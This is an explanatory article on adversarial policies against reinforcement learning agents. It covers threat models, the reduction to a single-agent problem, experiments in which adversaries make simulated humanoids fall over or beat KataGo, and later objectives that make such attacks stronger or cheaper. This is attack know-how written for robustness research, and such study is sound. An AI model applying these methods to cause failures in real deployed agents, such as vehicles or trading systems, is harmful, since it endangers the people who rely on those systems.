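# Adversarial policies: attacking reinforcement learning agents through the behaviour of another agent

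## What the attacker can do: definitions and threat model

An adversarial policy is a way of acting that one agent learns in order to make another agent fail. The two agents share an environment, such as a board game, a simulated football pitch or a road. The attacker (the person or organisation that wants the failure) controls one agent, the adversary, and can influence the other, the victim, only as any participant could. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) described this form of attack and used it to make simulated humanoid robots lose to opponents that mostly fell over. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) later used it against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

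### Agents, policies and games

The victims in this research are agents trained by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error. An agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it more often takes actions that lead to more reward. The result is a policy, a rule that takes in an observation and gives a probability for each available action. The policy is now usually a neural network. For example, a policy for the video game Pong takes in the last few screen images and gives the probability of moving the paddle up or down. Early rewards usually count for more than late ones, because a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a little below 1.

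The standard model for one agent is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action. "Markov" means that the current state holds everything relevant to what happens next. A Markov game extends the model to several agents, so the next state depends on all their actions. The game is zero-sum if whatever one player gains the other loses.

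Developers often train game-playing agents by self-play, in which the agent's opponents are current or past copies of itself. Ideally, this training would reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing only its own. In a two-player zero-sum game, no opponent, adversarial or otherwise, can push an equilibrium player's average payoff below a fixed amount, the value of the game. Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium. This gave some reason to hope that self-play agents would be hard to attack. Adversarial policies are one way to test how close practical training comes to the ideal.

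### Tampering with the victim's input, and acting in front of it

The first attacks on neural network policies altered the victim's input. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, took policies for four Atari games and changed the screen images on their way from the game to the network. They computed, for every pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would push the network away from its preferred action, and shifted every pixel by the same tiny amount $\epsilon$ in that direction:

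$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $\theta$ are the network's weights, and the loss $J$ grows as the output $y$ moves away from the preferred action. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 in many cases cut the victim's score by half or more. Storing the image at ordinary 8-bit precision erases a change this small.

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, ran the same kind of attack on Pong and found it far more effective than random noise. They also tried perturbing the image only when the victim's value estimate was high, meaning it was about to score. This altered about 120 frames per episode and did much more damage than perturbing every tenth frame, which altered about 125.

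Both experiments assume that the attacker can alter the data passing from the victim's sensors to its network, but few real attackers have that access. Gleave and colleagues give two examples. A pedestrian can appear in a self-driving car's camera images by stepping into the road, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. A trader can send an exchange orders that appear in a rival's market data feed, but cannot rewrite a third party's orders. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Gleave added that someone who can already write arbitrary noise into a robot's sensors has much easier ways of breaking it. Wang and colleagues raise the same objection to an attack by Lan and colleagues, who inserted two extra moves into the positions that KataGo evaluated, because anyone able to dictate an opponent's moves could make it resign.

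Tampering does happen, and it is still commonly studied. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats altered observations as a widely adopted setting and defends it as a model of sensor-level interference. The difficulty of such interference varies greatly with the target. In *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) give the example of air traffic control, where falsifying a radar reading may require physical access to the sensor or breaking into the communication system, while flying a commercial drone nearby requires neither.

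In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) list four parts of the exchange between a victim and its environment that an outsider could corrupt: the state, the observation, the victim's action and the reward. An adversarial policy changes the state, and therefore what the victim observes, only through its own actions, under the same rules as any other participant. It does not overwrite any of the four directly.

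In the robot games, acting in the environment can look much like tampering with the victim's observations, because the victim's network receives its opponent's joint positions as numbers and the adversary sets those numbers by moving its joints. When Filan raised this, Gleave replied that the adversary is constrained, since the physics simulator does not let limbs pass through each other, joints have limits, and a goalkeeper that strays too far from the goal loses. Attackers who tamper with observations, however, usually work under a limit that the adversary does not face, a cap on the size of the change. For example, *CIVA* (2026) describes a baseline attack in which a learned policy picks a perturbation $\delta_t$ at every step subject to $\|\delta_t\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. No such cap applies to an adversary's posture, so a guarantee that covers every perturbation smaller than $\epsilon$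 does not cover a goalkeeper writhing on the ground.

### From a two-player game to a single-agent problem

Gleave and colleagues write the contest as a two-player Markov game

$$M = \big(S, (A_\alpha, A_\nu), T, (R_\alpha, R_\nu)\big)$$

with $\alpha$ for the adversary and $\nu$ for the victim. $S$ is the set of states, and $A_\alpha$ and $A_\nu$ are the actions open to each player. At each step both players act, and $T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$ gives the probabilities of the next state $s'$. Each player $i$ then receives the reward $R_i(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu, s')$.

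Suppose now that the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$ stays fixed. "Fixed" does not mean predictable: the victim may still act at random, but in a given state the probabilities are always the same. For the adversary, the victim's move is then one more source of chance in the environment, like the roll of a die. The attacker can fold it into the rules:

$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad R'_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, s') = R_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu, s'), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$$

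With the victim's randomness averaged out, the probability of reaching $s'$ is

$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$$

The victim's action no longer appears as anyone's choice. What remains, $M_\alpha = (S, A_\alpha, T_\alpha, R'_\alpha)$, is an ordinary Markov decision process with a single decision-maker, and the attacker looks for the policy $\pi_\alpha$ with the largest expected value of

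$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R'_\alpha\big(s^{(t)}, a_\alpha^{(t)}, s^{(t+1)}\big)$$

Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can search for an adversarial policy. The attacker has to learn by playing, because even someone who knows the rules of the game perfectly does not know the transition function $T_\alpha$, which also depends on the victim's policy.

The reduction is exact only if the state includes everything that influences the victim's move. Some victims have a memory of earlier observations, so the state must include that memory, which an outside adversary cannot see. Most of the robot victims had such a memory, and the attack still worked on some of them.

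Tampering can also be reduced to a Markov decision process. McMahan and colleagues do this by fixing the victim and treating each permitted manipulation as an action of the attacker. They prove that, in environments with finitely many states, an attacker can compute the best attack in time polynomial in the size of the environment and of the victim's policy. If the attacker can alter observations, finding the victim's best defence is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no efficient method. These proofs concern their four kinds of manipulation and do not carry over directly to large neural networks, but they fit a pattern in which attacking one fixed policy is much easier than finding a policy that withstands every attack.

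The adversary's reward need not be the one the game's designer wrote. Liu and colleagues have the attacker minimise the victim's expected return, which makes the contest zero-sum even if the two agents began as partners. They also relax the assumption that the attacker controls the adversary completely. In their model, which suits a hijacked machine that partly resists, the agent follows the attacker's policy $\tilde\pi_\alpha$ with probability $\epsilon_\pi$ at each step and its original policy $\hat\pi_\alpha$ otherwise:

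$$\pi_\alpha(\cdot \mid s) = (1 - \epsilon_\pi)\,\hat\pi_\alpha(\cdot \mid s) + \epsilon_\pi\,\tilde\pi_\alpha(\cdot \mid s)$$

They prove that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the victim's loss is at most $2\epsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)^2$. This bound is weak for long tasks. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the victim can earn at most 100 in total, and the bound is below 100 only if the attacker controls fewer than one step in 200.

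*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) further extends the threat model to adversaries that take no part in the victim's task and only move about in the same open environment.

### Does the victim really stay fixed?

Everything above assumes that the victim does not change while the adversary trains. Gleave and colleagues argue that this is usually true, since developers tend to train a model once and deploy it with static weights. In safety-critical systems, engineers validate a model and then freeze it because further training could introduce new faults. An attacker who can run a copy of the victim, as anyone can with an open-source Go program, can keep that copy fixed even if the developer changes the original. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also assumes a victim with a fixed policy.

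The assumption is still generous. Gleave told Filan that he had some sympathy for the victims, because if someone could give him retrograde amnesia and play chess against him repeatedly, they would probably find a move that reliably made him do something stupid. A person who remembered the earlier games would notice after a loss or two.

An agent that kept learning after deployment might also notice, and the reduction would then fail because $T_\alpha$ would change as the agent learned. However, the robot victims had trained for hundreds of millions of time steps, and an agent that learned that slowly would lose a great many matches before it corrected anything.

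Victims also change when their developers retrain them. KataGo's developer began adding positions from the published attack to the program's training in late 2022, so an adversary trained against an old network faced a different opponent in the next one. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries against the later networks. Each release is a frozen victim while it is in use, so in practice an attacker needs to finish training before the next release.

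### Black-box, gray-box and white-box access

An attacker with black-box access sees only what the victim does. Gleave and colleagues gave their adversaries only this access, but let them play unlimited matches. A black-box attacker learns how the victim responds only in situations that the adversary manages to bring about. *RevengeBench* (2026), a benchmark for reconstructing game-playing programs from their behaviour, imposes the same restriction, because investigators cannot query a program directly and must choose opponents that draw out informative behaviour.

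With gray-box access, Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any input, including board positions that had never arisen in play, and read its output. They could not see the weights or compute gradients through them. This access is most useful to an adversary that plans ahead, because it can query the network for the victim's likely reply before making a move. Anyone with a runnable copy of the victim has at least this much access.

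A white-box attacker can read the network's weights and internal activations. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, measured how much this access helps in a simulated football game. At each step, some of their adversaries received the game state plus the victim's action probabilities, its value estimate (a prediction of its future reward), or the activations of its last hidden layer. The adversaries that saw the activations did as well after 5 million time steps as the black-box ones did after 50 million. Those that saw only the action probabilities and the value estimate also did better than the black-box adversaries, but by a smaller margin. A gray-box attacker could obtain both by querying the network, so part of the advantage does not require white-box access.

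Casper and colleagues expect white-box attacks to help defenders more than attackers, because developers always have white-box access to their own models and outsiders usually do not, except when a model is open source. They also question the assumption that an attacker can play unlimited games against the target. A developer who offers a system only through an online interface can cap the number of games, which may make a method that needs tens of millions of steps impractical.

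Labels such as "black-box" vary in meaning across the literature. In Huang and colleagues' work, the "black-box" attacker cannot see the victim's network but has access to the training environment. It trains a substitute policy there, computes perturbations on the substitute and applies them to the victim. This worked less well than attacking with direct access to the victim's network, but still lowered scores considerably in most games. Gleave's adversary instead trains against the victim itself.

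### Exploitability, and why an adversary need not play well

The best response to a policy is whichever policy scores highest against it. A victim's exploitability is the amount by which a best response beats the value of the game. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write the shortfall of player $i$'s policy $\pi_i$ as

$$\delta_i(\pi_i) = v_i^* - v_i\big(\pi_i, b(\pi_i)\big)$$

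where $v_i^*$ is the value of the game to that player and $b(\pi_i)$ is the best response. For an equilibrium policy the shortfall is zero.

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through. Let a win score 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and let the victim play rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. Because the victim is fixed, the game reduces to three options with known average payoffs:

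| The adversary always plays | Wins | Loses | Average gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Paper | 40% | 30% | +0.1 |
| Scissors | 30% | 40% | −0.1 |

Mixing the three moves only averages these figures, so always playing paper is the best response. The value of the game is 0, and the victim's exploitability is 0.1 per round.

Always playing paper profits from this victim's bias, but an opponent that always plays scissors beats it every round, so its own exploitability is 1, the maximum. No opponent can exploit the equilibrium player, which chooses each move with probability 1/3, but that player gains nothing on average from this victim because its wins and losses cancel.

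This distinguishes an adversarial policy from a stronger player and suggests a test. The adversary should beat the victim but lose to some opponent that the victim beats. In the example, that opponent is the player who always chooses scissors. The victim gains 0.1 a round against it, but it wins every round against the player who always chooses paper. Circular results like these are called non-transitive. Wang and colleagues explicitly adopt this test, with human amateurs in the role of the scissors player. They write that they would have hesitated to call their result an attack if they had merely found a faster way to train a Go program better than KataGo.

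In a large game nobody can compute a best response exactly (Go has roughly $10^{172}$ possible states). A trained adversary's performance gives a lower bound on how well the best response would do. Gleave and colleagues could therefore conclude from their adversaries' wins that the robot victims and their self-play opponents had not reached an equilibrium. A failed attack doesn't show that the players have reached one, since training may have missed a better adversary.

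Exploitability alone is also a crude measure. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They propose measuring how much training it takes to learn the exploit. Wang and colleagues report how much compute it took to train their adversaries and how much search the adversaries use per move, partly to rule out the trivial attack of training KataGo for longer than its developer did.

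Casper and colleagues use a broader definition that does not require non-transitivity. They count any policy that is good at making its target fail, so by their standard a grandmaster is an adversarial policy against a beginner. The stricter definition tells us more about the victim, because a loss to an opponent that amateurs can beat must come from a specific weakness. However, it does not show how large that weakness is. Gleave gave Filan the contrived example of an optimal player modified to resign when it recognises one particular weak opponent. That player would count as vulnerable under the stricter definition, although almost nobody would ever encounter the flaw.

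The test also works only if the agents are competing. In driving, which is largely cooperative, even an optimal policy may be exploitable. For example, a car that rightly brakes for pedestrians will also brake for one who steps out just to delay it. Behzadan and Munir had already set an adversarial car against autonomous vehicles in 2019, but Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games to avoid this problem.

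## Training an adversary against a fixed victim: the simulated robot experiments

Gleave and colleagues tried the attack on simulated robots in 2019 and published the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2020. For victims, they used eleven policies that a team at OpenAI had trained and released. They froze these policies and trained a new opponent against each one. Gleave told Filan that this seemed fairer than attacking agents they had trained themselves, because nobody could then blame the results on poor training by his team.

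### The games and the victims

The games come from Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, who built them to show that competition in a very simple world can produce complicated physical skills. Two robots meet in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Most of the robots are humanoids with 17 motorised joints, and the rest are four-legged "ants" with eight. Each robot observes the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints, plus the positions of its opponent's joints. Gleave and colleagues used four games:

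- **Kick and Defend** is a penalty shootout between humanoids. The kicker wins if the ball goes between the posts. Otherwise the goalkeeper wins, provided it has stayed within 3 units of a goal that is 6 units wide.
- **You Shall Not Pass** starts with two humanoids face to face. The runner wins if it reaches the finish line, and the blocker wins if it does not.
- **Sumo Humans** puts two humanoids in a round arena. A player wins by still standing after the other has fallen.
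- **Sumo Ants** is the same contest between ants.

The experiments used one victim for You Shall Not Pass, three for Kick and Defend, three for Sumo Humans, and four for Sumo Ants. The You Shall Not Pass victim, the runner, reacts only to what it currently observes, while the other ten use recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one time step to the next.

A humanoid with random weights cannot stand, let alone score a penalty, so a reward for winning alone would have taught it nothing. Bansal and colleagues therefore began with a second reward at every step, for things like staying upright and moving forward, and phased it out:

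$$r_t = \alpha_t s_t + (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathbb{I}[t = T]\,R$$

Here $s_t$ is the reward for basic movement, $R$ is the reward for the result of the match, and $\mathbb{I}[t=T]$ is 1 at the last step and 0 before it. The weight $\alpha_t$ fell to zero over roughly the first 10 to 15% of training, after which the reward depended only on the result.

When each agent trained against the newest version of its opponent, one side tended to pull ahead early and the other never recovered. Bansal and colleagues got better results by picking a random older version of the opponent for each match. The victims trained this way for 680 to 1,360 million time steps.

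The agents became quite capable, learning moves for which nobody had written a reward. Blockers raised an arm to stop the runner, and runners learned to duck under it. Wrestlers adopted a stable stance and knocked opponents over with their heads, while kickers darted left and right near the ball to wrong-foot the goalkeeper.

### Training the adversary

The attacker first chooses which side to play. In the two asymmetric games, Gleave and colleagues trained the goalkeeper and the blocker as adversaries against the kicker and the runner. They then built the frozen victim into the simulator, which made training the adversary an ordinary single-agent problem.

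The adversary's network starts with random weights. It receives a reward only when the match ends, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. Unlike the victims, it gets no early help with standing or walking.

The adversary was trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm Bansal and colleagues had also used for the victims. PPO alternates between playing a batch of matches with the current policy and adjusting that policy. It also trains a value function to predict the eventual result from the current situation. Comparing what happened after each action with this prediction gives the action's estimated advantage $\hat{A}_t$, which is positive if things went better than expected. The adversary can therefore learn about a movement in the middle of a match from a reward given at the end. If the victim starts to stumble after a particular twitch, the predicted result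 improves immediately, which raises the twitch's estimated advantage.

PPO then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, but only by a limited amount per batch. It maximises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(l_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(l_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big], \qquad l_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

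where $l_t$ compares the action's probability under the new weights $\theta$ with its probability under the weights that played the batch. Gleave and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.2. Suppose the old policy chose some action with probability 0.10. If the action turned out well, the objective stops improving once its probability passes 0.12, and if it turned out badly, once its probability drops below 0.08. The limit matters because the estimates are noisy, and a large step based on a lucky batch can wreck a policy that was working.

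Each batch held 16,384 time steps from eight parallel simulations, and the algorithm passed over it four times. Training ran for 20 million time steps, or about 1,220 batches, and took around eight hours on four cores of a server processor.

Gleave had not expected this to work. He told Filan that he saw no way for an agent to learn from such a sparse reward against an already capable victim, but that his co-author Michael Dennis was stubborn enough to keep trying. They also tried the more obvious plan of taking a normal opponent, which already wins a good share of its matches, and training it further against the frozen victim, but it did not improve. Gleave thinks this is because self-play had reached a local equilibrium, where small changes to the opponent's style gain nothing but a completely different style gains a lot. A network with random weights starts far from the normal style and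 can find the more successful one.

Gleave and his colleagues often stress that the adversaries trained for less than 3% as long as their victims. That figure is right for a single run, but they trained five adversaries per victim from different random seeds and used the best one for the main results. The five runs total 100 million steps, or 7 to 15% of the victim's training. They had also searched through 100 combinations of training settings on Kick and Defend and Sumo Humans. A real attacker would also keep the best of several runs, so the reported win rates are a fair guide to what an attacker can achieve with this method, but not to how a typical run turns out. Even with these additions, the attack takes little compute, as Gleave put a single experiment at under 24 hours on a desktop computer.

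### Win rates and behaviour

Gleave and colleagues played 1,000 matches for each pairing. The table combines figures from their paper and their slides for a later talk. The normal opponents are agents that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play.

| Game | Victim | Adversary wins | Normal opponent wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | The only runner | 86% | 47% |
| Kick and Defend | One of three kickers | 93% | 80% |
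| Sumo Humans | Wrestler 1 | 88% | not stated |
| Sumo Humans | Wrestler 2 | 62% | 71% |
| Sumo Humans | Wrestler 3 | 45% | higher than the adversary |
| Sumo Ants | Four ants | poor results | higher than the adversary |

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary never stands up. It drops to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner, which could go past, falls over without being touched. This is the experiment's clearest and most often cited result, but it comes from only one runner, because Bansal and colleagues released only one.

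The adversarial goalkeeper also spends the match wriggling on the ground and doesn't try to block the ball. The kicker often fails to kick at all and sometimes falls. The improvement over a normal goalkeeper looks modest because kickers were already losing most shootouts, but the kicker's share of wins fell from at most 20% to at most 7%. Some of the adversary's wins come simply from the kicker missing, since goalkeepers that moved at random or not at all won 30 to 50% of the time.

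In Sumo Humans, falling over loses the match, so the adversary can't win by writhing on the floor. Instead, it kneels in a stable position in the middle of the arena and waits. Wrestler 1 tries to tackle it and falls in 88% of matches. The other two wrestlers do better, losing to the adversary less often than to normal opponents. It is still odd that an agent can do nearly as well as trained wrestlers without trying to knock anyone over, but the result is much weaker than the one in You Shall Not Pass.

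The attack failed in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the victim observes fewer joint positions there, so the adversary can influence less of what it observes, although an ant is also harder to topple.

Both clear successes came from adversaries on the side that wins if nothing happens. A goalkeeper only needs the kicker to malfunction, whereas an adversarial kicker would have to disable the goalkeeper and then score. Gleave told Filan that reinforcement learning is generally bad at finding such two-stage plans. Early experiments had worked slightly better with the goalkeeper as the adversary, and the team did not go back to the kicker after improving its method. Gleave suspected that an adversarial kicker exists but would be much harder to train. Neither player wins by default in Sumo, and the adversaries had no general advantage over normal opponents there. The experiments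 are therefore stronger evidence that an adversary can make a victim fail at a task than that it can beat the victim at one.

### How changes to the scoring affect the results

The victims trained under Sumo rules in which a match was a tie if a player fell before its opponent had touched it. Gleave and colleagues instead awarded the match to the player still standing, to allow attacks that work without contact. Some of wrestler 1's falls might therefore have counted as ties under the original rules.

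This does not fully excuse the victims' falls. Bansal and colleagues gave both players −1,000 for a tie, the same as for a loss, so the wrestlers always had an incentive not to fall over by themselves. But their training opponents had no incentive to provoke such a fall, since they would have lost 1,000 points too. The wrestlers had probably had little practice against anyone trying to make them fall without contact.

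The other two humanoid games involve a similar mismatch. In the original You Shall Not Pass, a blocker that stopped the runner earned 1,000 points if it was standing at the end and nothing if it was not. Successful goalkeepers earned an extra 500 for touching the ball and another 500 for finishing on their feet. Bansal and colleagues added these bonuses because they made the defending look more realistic. The adversary got its full reward for any win, so part of the contrast between upright defenders and an adversary on the floor comes from the difference in rewards. That difference does not explain the win rates, because blockers that lay motionless or moved at random won less than 1% of matches. The runner could also beat the adversary 99% of the time when it could not see the adversary's position, so the adversary was not physically blocking it.

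### An independent reimplementation

In the web article *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a separate team repeated the attack on the same released victims with newer software. They gave the adversary 1,000 points for a win and −1,000 otherwise, and trained it with PPO as before. Their adversaries won 71% of matches in You Shall Not Pass and 81% in Kick and Defend, again while on the ground. In Kick and Defend, the kicker failed to kick and lost when time ran out. The attack failed against all four ants, as it had for Gleave and colleagues.

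The effects were smaller and less consistent than in the original. The team's full table of results appears to list the victims' wins, since it shows the runner winning 30% of matches against the adversary. If so, the normal blocker won about 51% of its matches, and the adversary's win rate was 20 percentage points higher, compared with 39 points higher in the original. Two of the three kickers had win rates about 20 points lower against adversaries than against normal goalkeepers. The attack had no effect on the remaining kicker, which won about a third of its matches either way.

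The Sumo Humans figures are inconsistent. According to the text, the adversaries win 70%, 12% and 36% of matches against the three wrestlers. But in the table, wrestler 1 wins at least 37% of matches against every adversary, so it cannot also lose 70%. The figures show little more than that the outcome varied a great deal between victims, as it did in the original.

The reimplementation is evidence that the attack does not depend on one group's code, but not that it works on other victims, because the team attacked the same eleven networks. HumanCompatibleAI's *better-adversarial-defenses*, a follow-up that rebuilt You Shall Not Pass with a different training library, is even less independent because it came from Gleave's research centre.

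### Can an attacker exploit any fixed policy?

These experiments may seem bound to succeed, since the victim never changes and the attacker can play against it for millions of steps.

Taken literally, this objection is false. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) points out that a victim playing a Nash equilibrium would be safe, and such a victim can be fixed. The objection is more reasonable if it means that any policy short of an equilibrium has some weakness, and nobody would expect a humanoid trained in a complicated simulator to play an exact equilibrium.

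Gleave and colleagues accept that the result may look unsurprising at first, but they point out that these victims had trained specifically against opponents trying to beat them, and that self-play had produced systems strong enough to beat human professionals at Go and the video game Dota 2. They also note that the robot victims beat a range of opponents, unlike the agents Lanctot and colleagues studied in 2017, which adapted so closely to their training partners that they failed with anyone else.

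The victims may not have trained against a very wide range of opponents. Bansal and colleagues had noticed that very long training produced policies that did well against one type of opponent and poorly against opponents from a different random seed. They found that training a pool of three policies against one another made humanoid wrestlers significantly stronger than training a single policy by self-play. The released victims had trained in pairs, so each had faced many versions of one opponent, which gives some protection against unfamiliar behaviour but not much.

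Even so, the objection does not explain how the adversaries behaved. One would expect an agent with enough practice against a fixed runner to become very good at blocking that particular runner. It is much less obvious that lying on the floor would work better than blocking, or that an agent could discover this in eight hours of training.

The vulnerability would also have been hard to catch with ordinary testing. Gleave told Filan that the OpenAI team had evaluated its agents well by the standards of the field. In one test, Bansal and colleagues pushed a Sumo agent with simulated wind. At the weakest force, it stayed up for an average of 372 steps out of 500, compared with 179 for an agent that had only learned to walk. But the test had no opponent, and the researchers filled the part of the input that normally describes one with zeros, so they did not check whether seeing another robot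 could upset the agent's balance.

### How good were the victims?

The victims were state of the art for this kind of simulated control, but that standard was not very high. Gleave told Filan that the robots were decent at kicking but well below the level of top human players, and he considered it an open question whether the attack would work on a system that had beaten top humans. He suspected that it would work against a neural network acting alone. Programs that search ahead seemed much harder to attack, because the adversary would have to fool the program even after it had searched through the consequences of its mistake.

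These experiments left open the possibility that adversarial policies worked only against mediocre agents and would stop working as agents improved. Wang and colleagues later ruled this out for Go, where their adversaries won more than 97% of games against KataGo running with enough search to be superhuman. But we can't infer from this how a much more capable robot would do against an opponent writhing on the floor, because playing Go and staying upright are different skills. A better runner might well have learned to ignore a blocker that poses no obstacle.

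The slides by Gleave and colleagues list limits on the breadth of the experiments, which covered one family of environments and only victims trained by self-play. The adversary could also influence the victim's input unusually directly by moving its own joints, because the victim observed their positions. A robot that watched its opponent through a camera would receive the same posture as an image, and these experiments do not show whether the attack would still work.

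## Training objectives that make the attack stronger or cheaper

The basic attack trains the adversary only on whether it wins. A match also provides information about the victim's action at each step, how much that action depends on the adversary, and the victim's own rewards, which may not mirror the adversary's. An attacker with a copy of the victim can also inspect its network. Between 2021 and 2025, several research groups changed the training method to use some of this information, hoping for an adversary that wins more often or trains in less time. All of them kept the victim fixed.

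### Disturbing the victim when it attends to the adversary

Wu, Guo and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), argue that PPO by itself does nothing to look for a particular opponent's weakness. They add a term that pays the adversary for changing the victim's next action:

$$L_{ad} = \big\|\hat a_\nu^{(t+1)} - a_\nu^{(t+1)}\big\|_1 - \big\|\hat o_\nu^{(t+1)} - o_\nu^{(t+1)}\big\|_1$$

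Here $o_\nu$ and $a_\nu$ are the victim's observation and action in a recorded match. The hats mark what they would have been if the adversary had followed its updated policy one step earlier. The first part rewards a change in the victim's action, and the second subtracts the change in what the victim observed. Without the subtraction, the adversary could collect reward when the victim reacts sensibly, such as when a Pong player moves to follow a ball that has changed course. A large change of action after a small change of observation is more likely to be a mistake. However, the formula doesn't measure whether the new action is worse. Wu and colleagues instead assume that self-play has already brought the victim's usual action close to the best one.

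The attacker cannot replay a match to see what would have happened, so it trains two networks on the recorded matches. The first, $H$, predicts the victim's next observation from its current observation and both players' actions. The second, $F$, predicts the victim's action from its observation. Running $H$ and then running $F$ on its output gives the two quantities with hats.

The new term should count most when the victim's decision depends on the adversary. To measure this, Wu and colleagues use gradient saliency, a method for explaining a network's output by computing how strongly each input affects it. They keep only the inputs that describe the adversary, scale them by their importance, set the rest to zero, and compare the predicted action with the original one:

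$$I^{(t)} = \big\|F(o_\nu^{(t)}) - F\big(o_\nu^{(t)} \odot \tilde g^{(t)} \odot M\big)\big\|_\infty, \qquad \lambda^{(t)} = \frac{1}{1 + I^{(t)}}$$

The vector $\tilde g$ holds the importance of each input, $M$ is 1 for inputs that describe the adversary and 0 for the others, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If the adversary's part of the observation is enough to reproduce the victim's action, $I$ is near 0 and the weight $\lambda$ is near 1. If the prediction changes by 4, the weight falls to 0.2. The adversary then maximises $L_{PPO} + \lambda^{(t)} L_{ad}$.

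Wu and colleagues tested this on the released runner in You Shall Not Pass and on a Pong player they trained themselves. Averaged over eight training runs, their adversary won about 60% of matches against the runner, compared with about 50% for the basic attack. In Pong it won 100%, compared with 90%. The adversary also learned faster, reaching a 50% win rate against the runner after 11 million steps instead of 20 million. Its results varied less between runs.

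The improvement depends on choosing the weight $\lambda$ well. With a constant $\lambda$ the win rate fell back to about 50%, and with randomly generated explanations it fell to about 40%, which is worse than omitting the term. Three saliency methods all gave about 60%. The choice of distance also mattered, since an adversary trained with the $\ell_2$ norm did worse than the basic attack.

The attacker needs the victim's observation and action at every step, but not its weights. Replacing $F$ with the victim's real network made almost no difference. Wu and colleagues consider this access reasonable because both players are in the same environment and can see each other move. That is fair for Pong, but a humanoid's observation also includes the contact forces on its own body, and its action is a set of joint torques. An opponent cannot directly observe either. Wu and colleagues acknowledge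 that the attack becomes harder if the attacker has to infer this information.

### Games in which one player's gain is not the other's loss

The basic attack raises the adversary's reward and relies on the game to turn this into a loss for the victim, which is guaranteed only if the game is zero-sum. In Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, largely the same team points out that many games are not. A draw may cost both players points. In the strategy game StarCraft II, developers often give an agent rewards along the way, for instance for collecting resources, so an adversary can earn a good deal by building up its own economy without harming its opponent. Guo and colleagues therefore maximise the gap between the two players' expected rewards:

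$$\max_\theta\; V^\alpha_{\pi_\theta}(s) - V^\nu_{\pi_\theta}(s)$$

Because the victim's policy is fixed, both values depend only on the adversary's policy $\pi_\theta$. The attacker can train a second value network to predict the victim's future reward from the adversary's observations. This requires the victim's reward at each step, but not its observations or network. Guo and colleagues argue that players can usually work out this reward from wins, losses and statistics such as the number of units destroyed. If they can't, the attacker can train the adversary somewhere the rewards are visible and then use it elsewhere.

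Maximising a difference creates a technical problem, because an update that raises the adversary's value might raise the victim's by more. An earlier algorithm on which PPO builds, trust region policy optimization, comes with a lower bound $M^\alpha$ on the adversary's value after an update. Guo and colleagues prove a matching upper bound $M^\nu$ on the victim's value. Both bounds are exact at the old policy $\pi$. If the new policy $\pi'$ maximises $M^\alpha - M^\nu$, then

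$$V^\alpha_{\pi'} - V^\nu_{\pi'} \;\ge\; M^\alpha(\pi') - M^\nu(\pi') \;\ge\; M^\alpha(\pi) - M^\nu(\pi) \;=\; V^\alpha_{\pi} - V^\nu_{\pi}$$

so the gap cannot shrink. The working algorithm replaces these bounds with PPO's clipping, applied to each player's advantage separately, so the guarantee is for an idealised version of it.

*Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) shows that the same objective amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r^\alpha - r^\nu$ at each step. In a zero-sum game $r^\nu = -r^\alpha$, so the new reward is twice the old one and the best policy stays the same, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. The change can help in games that are not zero-sum. Suppose that a player scores 1,000 points for a win and −1,000 for a loss, and that both players score −1,000 for a draw. The basic adversary, trained on $r^\alpha$ alone, has no reason to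 prefer a draw to a loss. With the difference as its reward, it gets 2,000 for a win, −2,000 for a loss and 0 for a draw, so it learns to draw when it cannot win.

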